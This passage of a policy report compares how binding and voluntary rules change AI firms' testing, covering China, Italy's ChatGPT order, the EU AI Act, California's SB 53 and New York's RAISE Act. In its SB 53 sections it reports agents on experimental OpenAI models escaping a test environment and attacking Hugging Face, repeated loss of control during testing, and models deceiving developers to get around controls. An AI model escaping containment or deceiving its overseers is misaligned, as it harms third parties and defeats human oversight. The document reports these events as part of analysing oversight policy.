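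These recalls show that somebody noticed a fault and the company had to act on it. The voluntary reports under the Hiroshima process rarely provide such evidence. But so many recalls in the first year suggest that testing before release missed faults that ordinary use soon exposed. The 94% of devices without a recall may be reliable, or they may have too few users for anyone to notice a pattern. Large companies accounted for most of the recalls, perhaps because more hospitals use their products and because they have more staff to investigate complaints.

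We also can't attribute all of the testing to the law. A company that sells stroke software would test it anyway, since a missed stroke can lead to a lawsuit and few hospitals would buy an untested product. The requirement probably makes the most difference to companies that would otherwise have tested only after launch.

### China's filing before launch

China requires companies to test chatbots and other generative AI before offering them to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials apply this requirement to most public chatbots. In practice, companies launch only after the regulator has accepted their filing. Firms that use generative AI only internally are exempt.

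A technical standard from February 2024, since replaced by a national one, set out what to test. It listed 31 risks, including political content that the government forbids, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company had to write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and meet several pass marks:

- At least 90% of answers to a sample of 1,000 questions had to be acceptable.
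- The chatbot had to decline at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse.
- It could decline no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

If the company sampled 300 questions of each of the last two types, the chatbot would have to refuse at least 285 of the 300 it should refuse and no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. The third test stops a company from passing by building a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

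These instructions are much more precise than anything in Japan's guidelines or Local Law 144. Officials used the standard to judge filings even though it was not itself a law, so a company that ignored it risked being unable to launch. Guidance can evidently change what firms do if an official with power over a product's launch relies on it.

By the end of 2024, China's regulator had accepted 302 generative AI services. The company behind each one had to submit an assessment, so China has far more documented testing before release than a voluntary scheme would probably produce. The assessments are not public, so outsiders can see which services passed but not how hard the questions were or whether a company changed its model after failing.

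There is also little sign that the filing has led companies to publish tests for other dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud were among the companies that failed risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, though they may have done more than they published. A company that must pass a test on forbidden political content will assign staff to that first.

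The rules also require a provider that discovers illegal content after launch to stop the chatbot from generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Those reports go to officials, so outsiders cannot learn from them how often companies find problems themselves.

### Italy takes ChatGPT offline

The Italian case is useful because an authority stopped a product already in use, then published a dated account of what the company did. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off access there.

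Besides the leak, the authority was concerned that OpenAI had not told people it used their data to train its models, and had not established a legal basis for doing so. It was also concerned that ChatGPT gave false information about real people and did not check whether its users were children.

On 11 April the authority set out nine measures. If OpenAI carried out the most urgent ones by 30 April, ChatGPT could return to Italy, as Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) explains. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so, and ChatGPT was available again that day, 29 days after the first order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records how the company responded to each demand:

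| What the authority demanded | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data for training | Published an explanation and linked to it from the login and sign-up pages |
| Let people object to the use of their data | Added a form for users in Europe |
| Let people correct false information about them, or delete it if correction is impossible | Accepted requests by email or form, but was still researching correction |
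| Ask users their age | Asked for a date of birth, blocked under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan to verify ages by 31 May | Sent a list of options on 31 May and chose a supplier on 29 September |
| Run an information campaign, with content agreed in advance, by 15 May | Arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without the authority's agreement |

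OpenAI met the first four demands, at least in part, while ChatGPT was offline in Italy. Its response to the last two, which had later deadlines, was slower and led to disputes. The authority strongly objected to the campaign and later said that OpenAI's further plans for newspapers and television fell below its expectations. The authority had also wanted a working age-verification system by 30 September, but on 29 September OpenAI was still describing what it intended to introduce.

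OpenAI probably had less reason to hurry once Italians could use ChatGPT again, but the later demands were also harder to meet. A company can add a date-of-birth box in an afternoon, whereas verifying ages involves identity documents or an estimate from a photograph. The difference in speed suggests that the ban made OpenAI act faster, but the difference in difficulty could also explain it.

Some of the quick changes were also shallow. For example, a twelve-year-old can get past the age check by entering a false date of birth. Most of the changes concerned privacy notices and users' rights, so they are not evidence that OpenAI tested its models more thoroughly.

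Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that none of this would have happened voluntarily, which goes a little too far. OpenAI told the authority that it had written the first draft of a data protection assessment on 24 February 2023, almost three months after it launched ChatGPT but more than a month before the order. The final version is dated 19 May. So OpenAI was already doing some work before the order, but the order almost certainly sped up the changes, and OpenAI might never have made some of them without it.

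### The fine that did not survive

In November 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The authority found, among other things, that OpenAI had lacked a legal basis, lacked age checks, failed to report the March 2023 leak to the authority and failed to carry out the earlier campaign. OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision.

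The court ruled that the Italian authority no longer had the power to decide the case, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under EU data protection law, a company with a base in one member state deals mainly with that country's authority. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base. Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the Italian authority should then have passed the case to Ireland, because it had not yet reached a final decision.

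The court based this largely on an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The opinion is not binding, but it helped to defeat the penalty. The court described it as soft law that offers authoritative guidance on how to apply the regulation.

The Irish authority will presumably take up the allegations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). If it does, a decision would come more than three years after the events. No other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch by March 2026. Fines are also rare under this law. Only 1.3% of cases led to one between 2018 and 2023, according to official figures cited in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

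OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023 in response to Italy's order, and the court's decision did not require it to reverse those changes. A study that counted only fines would miss them and conclude that Italy had achieved nothing. The order worked because it had immediate consequences for the company. A fine that comes 19 months later, and that a court may cancel, gives a company much less reason to act quickly.

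Two Irish cases also suggest that a regulator's power to stop a practice matters more than its power to fine. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the Irish authority intervened. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on its models' output. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently. In a different kind of dispute, over Grok's images, Japan's minister could only send X a request, and was still waiting for an answer in January 2026.

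A ban can also remove a product without improving it, since a company that doesn't need the market can leave. Italy has blocked DeepSeek's chatbot because the company did not engage with European data protection rules.

### Which features go with changed practice?

The clearest contrast is between New York and the two regimes that require proof before launch. Nearly every company that lawfully sells AI stroke software in the US or a public chatbot in China has submitted test results to an official. In New York, an employer can use a hiring tool without showing anyone an audit, and officials don't know which employers should have one.

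That contrast overstates the effect of the law, because governments tend to require approval for products that companies already have strong reasons to test. A hospital, for example, is a more demanding customer than a bank that wants to sort job applications. The Italian order is better evidence because it allows a comparison of the same company and product before and after. OpenAI made several changes within a month of losing access to the Italian market.

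A testing law needs to make clear which firms it covers and what testing is enough. Local Law 144 gives employers an exact formula but vaguely defines the tools it applies to, and most employers that replied to the researchers said they were exempt. The American rules on medical devices have the opposite weakness, since a company that makes stroke software knows it needs clearance but may get it without a clinical study. China's standard was clear on both points, but a likely drawback is that companies concentrate on the risks it lists.

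Someone also has to check the test results. The 32 companies in New York had all published an audit, which was more than most had done, but the state's auditors still found many possible violations that the city had missed. Requiring proof before launch would have helped little if the same city officials had approved those audits. The FDA has specialist reviewers who can refuse clearance, but they can't test a device in every hospital, so the agency also needs companies to report on the device once it is in use.

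## What have binding laws changed at the leading AI developers?

Binding laws have so far changed what the leading developers publish and report more than how they test their models. Most of these companies already had a safety framework when the laws took effect. Some frameworks have since become more complete, and reports that companies used to publish when they chose now have deadlines. No fine under these laws was publicly known by early December 2026. The worst known failure, an attack by OpenAI's test models on another company, fell outside California's reporting rules.

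### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into their products. Since 2 August 2025, companies that offer such a model in the EU have had to document it, share information with firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), but these duties do not include safety testing.

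Testing is compulsory only for models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate smaller models too. The developer must then:

- notify the Commission
- test the model, including by attacking it
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities
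- protect the model against theft and tampering.

Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of this. Its AI Office received information from the developers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, according to the European Commission. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, access models and order a company to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), and can order a model off the market (Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

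The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties. The requests show that the office is using its powers, but they do not yet show that any developer has changed a test as a result.

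The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover particular uses such as recruitment, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The firm that sells the hiring tool therefore has another year before these rules apply to its European customers.

### The code of practice

The EU also published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the duties it covers are binding under the AI Act. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must show this by other means.

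By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu were not on the list of signatories.

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Much of it repeats what the companies had promised in Seoul, including a framework with risk thresholds, but several parts went further:

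- **Reports to a regulator.** The developer must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and tests by the time it releases the model. The office may accept the full report up to 15 working days late if it has received an interim one.
- **Outside testers.** Independent experts must evaluate the model, unless it resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified tester.
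- **Required risks.** The developer must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
- **Incident deadlines.** The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.
- **Named responsibilities.** The developer must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it independently, and must give these people enough staff, money and computing power.

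OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the code appeared. The code's list of required risks includes a closely related one, which OpenAI agreed to assess by signing.

The duty to name who is responsible addresses a weakness that outside reviewers saw at Google DeepMind. Almost a year after Google signed the code, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found it unclear who could halt a release. Google may have explained this privately to the AI Office, since the code does not require companies to publish their full frameworks. But companies may also be unsure what the duty means. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this part of the code that the European Commission published in October 2026, identifies the four responsibilities as the point most in need of clarification.

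### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would therefore fall under the EU's safety rules but neither state's. The state laws' heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

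SB 53 requires these large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside testers and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses the content; for example, it must describe its approach to outside testers but doesn't have to hire any.

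Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Misleading statements about compliance are illegal.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or their managers. Large developers must also give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns and keep them informed of the response. RAISE has no such protection, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

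| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Penalties available from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Incident report | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

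The EU could fine a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion up to $1.5 billion. Under SB 53, the same developer could be fined at most $1 million for a single violation, or 0.002% of its revenue, so the publicity and lawsuits that might follow are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

New York is still preparing to enforce its law. On 10 November 2026, it opened a website for developers to register, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

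### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required for such models. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. If the group was right, OpenAI broke the law as well as its own policy.

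OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

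Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The dispute also shows a weakness in the law's design, which gives a company that expects lawsuits a reason to write a vague framework. SB 53 holds a company to its own framework, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one.

### An attack that California's law did not cover

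In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly, although SB 53 had not required it to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic" risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's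 controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An expensive break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside all of these categories.

The EU did not do much better. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to Yicai. OpenAI already had to report serious incidents, although the Commission could not yet enforce that duty. But the Act's rules mostly apply to models that a company has put on the market, and the models in this case were experimental.

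In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing, and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that stricter rules would also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. That may be true, but the law's failure to cover models in training or testing is a real gap regardless of OpenAI's motives.

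California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and obstructed the state's investigation. It also alleges that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state claims that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has tested these allegations.

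The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The case may still rely on SB 53, because an unfair competition claim can be based on a breach of another law. But the state's most serious action against a leading developer is based at least partly on laws much older than the AI industry. The figure of 80 incidents is some of the best evidence of how well a developer controls its models in testing, and OpenAI gave it to an office that could issue subpoenas.

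### Comparing the documents before and after

If the laws had pushed unwilling companies into writing safety frameworks, frameworks should have appeared at companies that had none. That has hardly happened. All 12 companies on METR's list had published at least a draft before the EU's duties began in August 2025. Six of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index show what happened to the documents themselves:

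| Developer | Before August 2025 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Voluntary framework since 2023 | Separate framework for SB 53; voluntary one no longer promises to pause alone |
| OpenAI | Voluntary framework since 2023 | Separate framework for legal duties |
| Google DeepMind | Voluntary framework since 2024 | Now covers manipulation and internal use, and says more about misaligned models |
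| Meta | Voluntary framework since February 2025 | More detail on risks and threats |
| xAI | Draft since February 2025 | Final version, but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision |
| Mistral | None published | None published |

Google DeepMind's additions to its framework are the best evidence that the laws affected what companies assess. The EU's code requires signatories to consider manipulation, and DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025, weeks after the code's duties began. SB 53 requires large developers to address internal use. But DeepMind had already written in February 2025 about models that deceive their developers, so its work on misalignment was partly under way. DeepMind might have added manipulation anyway, because regulators and companies read the same research.

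xAI's overdue final framework appeared in August 2025, the same month that the EU's duties began. The timing suggests that the law helped, though xAI was also under public criticism for the delay.

Mistral has no public framework, even though it signed the whole code. It may have given one to the AI Office privately, or it may believe that its models do not pose systemic risk. Either way, the code has not made Mistral's testing policy public. The three Chinese companies in the index also lack frameworks, and the American laws may not apply to them if their models or revenues are too small.

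Anthropic and OpenAI each now have a framework for their legal duties alongside a separate safety policy. TensorFeed, a small AI news site, reports that Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI published its legal framework in May 2026. Much of what such frameworks describe may be existing practice, but a company can now be fined for ignoring its own framework.

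The disadvantage of the split is that a company can keep its more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy and drop them without legal consequences, if the courts treat only the compliance framework as binding. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February, by contrast, it could argue that the company's main safety framework was legally binding. Two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause that had been in its voluntary policy. SB 53 would not have prevented this even with a single document, because a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

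### Did tests, thresholds or reporting times change?

Thresholds have changed little. The five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds but doesn't specify what they should be.

There is even less evidence on whether the laws changed testing. The institute moved OpenAI to first place for risk assessment in 2026 because of its broader set of tests and its work with outside testers. OpenAI had been expanding both for years, and no independent analysis has separated the effect of the laws from that trend.

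The institute's overall grades support the same conclusion. It graded eight companies in both its winter 2025 and summer 2026 reports, a period that includes the first months of SB 53. Meta's grade rose, three companies' grades stayed the same and four fell. The grades are a poor measure of the laws' effect, since they also cover matters such as military work, and the institute added two indicators between the reports. But if the laws had transformed safety practice, we would expect more than one company's grade to rise.

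Meta improved its documents despite refusing to sign the EU's voluntary code, which suggests that a company can improve them without joining the code. SB 53 and the AI Act apply to Meta regardless, but the case doesn't show that these laws caused the improvement.

The clearest change is in when developers must publish their test results. Under SB 53, a large developer that published them weeks after releasing a new frontier model, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI with Grok 4, would be breaking the law. OpenAI released its report on GPT-5.3-Codex with the model, but this one case is weak evidence of the law's effect because OpenAI usually did this before the law existed. Comparing all major models released in the year before January 2026 with those released in the year after would provide better evidence.

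SB 53 may also have a loophole, because it does not count sharing a model as deployment if the main purpose is to let others develop or evaluate it. A company might try to use this exception for an "experimental" release like Google's, although that would be hard to defend if anyone could use the model.

Incident reports have deadlines for the first time, but the public will not see the reports in California or New York because both states exempt them from public records laws. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out the New York exemption. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly will discover incidents later and can report them later.

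### Do the laws only produce paperwork?

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides "disclosure of intent", but that catastrophic risks call for proof that safeguards work. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The two disputes with OpenAI support the second argument, since a watchdog raised one and the victim of an attack discovered the other.

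Defenders reply that disclosure is an ongoing process, and Brookings describes the yearly updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a continuous feedback loop. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the disclosures give the state data while leaving companies room to experiment. These are good reasons to begin with disclosure. But a feedback loop improves safety only if someone acts on the information, and there is little public evidence yet that California's officials have acted on the quarterly summaries.

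Independent audits would answer part of the criticism. Earlier versions of both SB 53 and RAISE required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement. Illinois's 2026 law is similar but also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year (KPMG (2026)). If the audits find problems that the companies' own reports left out, that would be strong evidence that California's approach is too weak.

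### Laws that copy what companies already do

CSIS found that the strictest American proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. This suggests that most of the frameworks would exist without the law.

Binding laws do more to reach companies that never made voluntary commitments than to stop others from going backwards. Under SB 53, a future developer with enough revenue will need a framework whether it wants one or not. But the law lets companies weaken their frameworks, and four leading developers have retreated from promises to pause. The law does prevent a company from quietly ignoring its framework or deleting it altogether.

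Companies' lobbying suggests that they expected the laws to require more than paperwork. Meta opposed RAISE through several industry groups and called for federal law to override state rules, according to the Future of Life Institute. However, those groups opposed a stricter version than the one New York's governor signed. One of them, CCIA, objected that both state laws target large developers but overlook smaller ones and firms that later modify a model. California will review its definitions every year from 2027, which could address part of that objection.

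### Delay and thin enforcement

The EU's postponement affects high-risk systems such as the hiring tool, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it leaves the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models intact. Criticism of the delay therefore applies much more to the hiring tool than to OpenAI. The leading developers did have a year without enforcement, which gave them time to prepare but also meant they could miss the first deadlines without being fined.

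Staffing is a bigger problem. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report that Lawfare cites recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, less than four months before the law takes effect (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

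The Commission has a panel of 60 independent experts, a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for complaints from firms that build on the models. A small office can also do a lot if it supervises only a few companies, and this one has 36 people for perhaps a dozen developers. That is a better ratio of staff to companies than New York City ever had for inspecting hiring tools. But the office's staff must evaluate models that the developers' own, much larger teams struggle to control.

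American companies also have reason to doubt that the state laws will last. The Trump administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and wants Congress to override them. A developer that expects either effort to succeed may do only the minimum the laws require in the meantime.

From January 2027, California must publish summaries of reported incidents, with the companies' names removed. OpenAI alone reportedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times in the year the first summary will cover. If that summary lists few or no incidents, the definition of an incident is probably too narrow for the state to learn from the reports how well developers monitor their models.

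## Which rules move firms when voluntary and binding ones are compared directly?

Firms name binding laws as an influence on their AI practices far more often than they name broad principles. But they name detailed voluntary standards nearly as often as the EU's AI Act. The few direct comparisons of binding and voluntary rules mostly concern what managers say or when products reach a market, so they provide little evidence about testing.

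### What firms say influences them

In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, included in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, firms could name several rules that influence their decisions about responsible AI, meaning practices intended to make AI safe, fair and reliable.

| Rule | Legal force | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Binding | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but only partly in effect | 41% | 43% |
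| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | Voluntary | Not an option | 36% |
| US government's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Not an option | 33% |
| US executive order on AI | Mainly binds federal agencies | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | Voluntary | 21% | 16% |
| None of these, or no change | | 17% | 12% |

The 27-point gap between the AI Act and the OECD principles is too large to be due to chance. But legal force can't explain why more than twice as many firms named ISO/IEC 42001 as the OECD principles, since both are voluntary. The standard specifies what kind of management system a firm should build, and an auditor can certify the result, so a customer can ask for the certificate. Customers have much less to ask for when a firm adopts a principle such as "AI should be robust."

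McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) drew its latest answers from about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. They are more likely than most managers to know these rules by name, and firms that employ such people are probably more careful than average. The survey also excluded China.

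The changes between the two years are weak evidence of a trend. If each survey had about 500 respondents, the two-point rise for the AI Act would be well within the margin of error of about six points. The share of firms that named no rule may have fallen partly because of the two new options, since a firm that followed only the American framework could not select it in 2024. The executive order's share rose even though the Trump administration had revoked the Biden-era order in early 2025. Some respondents may have meant a newer order, or may still have been using practices adopted under the old one.

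McKinsey suggests that firms increasingly manage AI risks for business value rather than compliance. One supporting result is that 71% of organisations said they were actively reducing the risk of inaccurate output, compared with 53% for the risk of breaking regulations. An inaccurate chatbot costs a retailer money regardless of regulation. McKinsey also relies on a decline in the influence of some regulations, but the AI Act's influence did not decline. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it has an interest in presenting AI risk management as profitable.

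McKinsey also used firms' answers to score their responsible-AI practices from 1 to 4. Between 2024 and 2025, the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in Europe, from 2.2 to 2.5 in Asia-Pacific and from 2.1 to 2.2 in North America. If European law were responsible for Europe's progress, Europe should have improved more than the other regions:

- Europe's rise − Asia-Pacific's rise = 0.3 − 0.3 = 0
- Europe's rise − North America's rise = 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2

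The estimated effect is therefore either zero or a modest improvement, depending on the comparison. Neither estimate is reliable, because South Korea has its own binding AI law and many Asian and American firms sell in Europe.

### An experiment with American managers

An experiment avoids some of these problems by randomly assigning which rule each participant hears about. In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,245 American managers at healthcare, transport and retail businesses with at least 50 employees. The published version is *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024).

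The researchers randomly divided the managers into five groups of roughly equal size. Everyone read that AI was spreading through business. The control group then read that managers would need to think about bias, safety, privacy and whether people could understand the AI's decisions, with no mention of regulation. The other groups read about one of the following:

- the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a proposed general law that would make firms disclose how their AI worked and what effects it had
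- the approach of their own industry's regulator
- existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights
- California's new privacy law.

Managers then said how many business processes they would use AI in over the following year, from none to ten or more. The average was 3.4. They also rated the importance of several ethical issues, including safety. This is how each group differed from the control group:

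| What managers read about | Planned uses of AI | Concern for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed general law | −0.55 | +0.24 |
| Their industry's regulator | −0.39 (not significant) | +0.30 |
| Existing laws | −0.62 | +0.25 |
| California privacy law | −0.44 | +0.19 |

The proposed general law cut planned uses by about 16%. The safety figures are in standard deviations of an underlying scale of concern. A rise of 0.30 would move a manager from the middle of the control group to about the 62nd percentile, a noticeable but modest change.

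Managers scaled back their plans at least as much when reminded of laws that already applied as when told about a new one. Many had presumably not been thinking about the existing laws. A binding rule may therefore have little influence on a manager who has forgotten it, and some of a new law's effect could come from the publicity around it.

In the experiment's one message about soft law, transport managers read that the road safety regulator was issuing voluntary guidance on self-driving vehicles and removing barriers to innovation, while existing safety standards stayed in force. Their concern for safety rose by 0.57, compared with 0.34 among transport managers who read about the general law. Planned use of AI didn't fall among the managers who read about the voluntary guidance.

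There is only weak evidence that voluntary guidance makes managers more careful without discouraging them from using AI. Transport managers didn't significantly reduce their planned use of AI after reading about either voluntary guidance or binding laws, so the difference may lie in the industry rather than the type of rule. Only about 50 managers saw the message about voluntary guidance. Its effect on planned use could have been anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about two-fifths, and the difference between 0.57 and 0.34 could easily be chance.

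The results also concern intentions. In their Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers acknowledge that they did not observe behaviour. Managers spent an average of seven minutes on the survey, and they could say that safety is important without having to act on it. None of the main questions covered whether they would test a system before using it.

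The finding about adoption has some real-world support, since some New York employers stopped using automated hiring tools because of the city's audit law. There is no similar evidence that the managers' greater concern for safety would lead to more testing. After reading about the general law, they planned to put a larger share of their AI budget into strategy, which might or might not include testing, and a smaller share into training staff to use AI.

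### Products that reached Europe later

Companies that sell the same product under different laws offer another comparison, because the company and its engineers stay the same. Several well-known AI products reached the EU later than other markets:

| Product | Available elsewhere | Available in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | US and UK, March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | US, September 2023; UK, October 2024 | March 2025 |
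| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | US, October 2024; UK, December 2024 | Spring 2025 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | US and Japan, December 2024 | February 2025 |

Google's EU launch of Bard is the best evidence that a binding law changed more than a launch date. In June 2023 Ireland's data protection authority said Google had planned to launch Bard that week without giving it a detailed briefing or an assessment of the privacy risks. Google postponed the launch. By July it had given users more information and control, and had agreed to review Bard after three months in the EU and report to the authority, which is a form of post-deployment monitoring. However, the authority was concerned with personal data, so this doesn't show that Google tested Bard's answers more thoroughly.

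Meta also altered the product Europeans received. Its assistant launched in the EU with text features only, running on a model that Meta said it had not trained on EU users' data. This difference again mainly concerns privacy.

Apple blamed its delay in bringing the AI features to EU iPhones on the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products. The company argued that complying could weaken its users' privacy and security. It did not claim to need more time to test the AI. The update that brought the features to EU iPhones also introduced the Japanese-language version, which no Japanese AI law had delayed. Part of Europe's wait might therefore have happened anyway while Apple worked on other languages.

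OpenAI delayed Sora in Britain as well as the EU, even though Britain had no general AI law, so the AI Act can't be the whole explanation. Britain's data protection law does, however, closely resemble the EU's. It is unclear whether OpenAI used the delay, which lasted less than three months, to test anything.

In these four cases, the documented differences are in timing, privacy and features. None shows a company running an extra safety test for Europe. A delay can still make a product safer for Europeans, because users elsewhere find faults first. The cases are also a poor sample, since products that launch everywhere on the same day rarely make the news.

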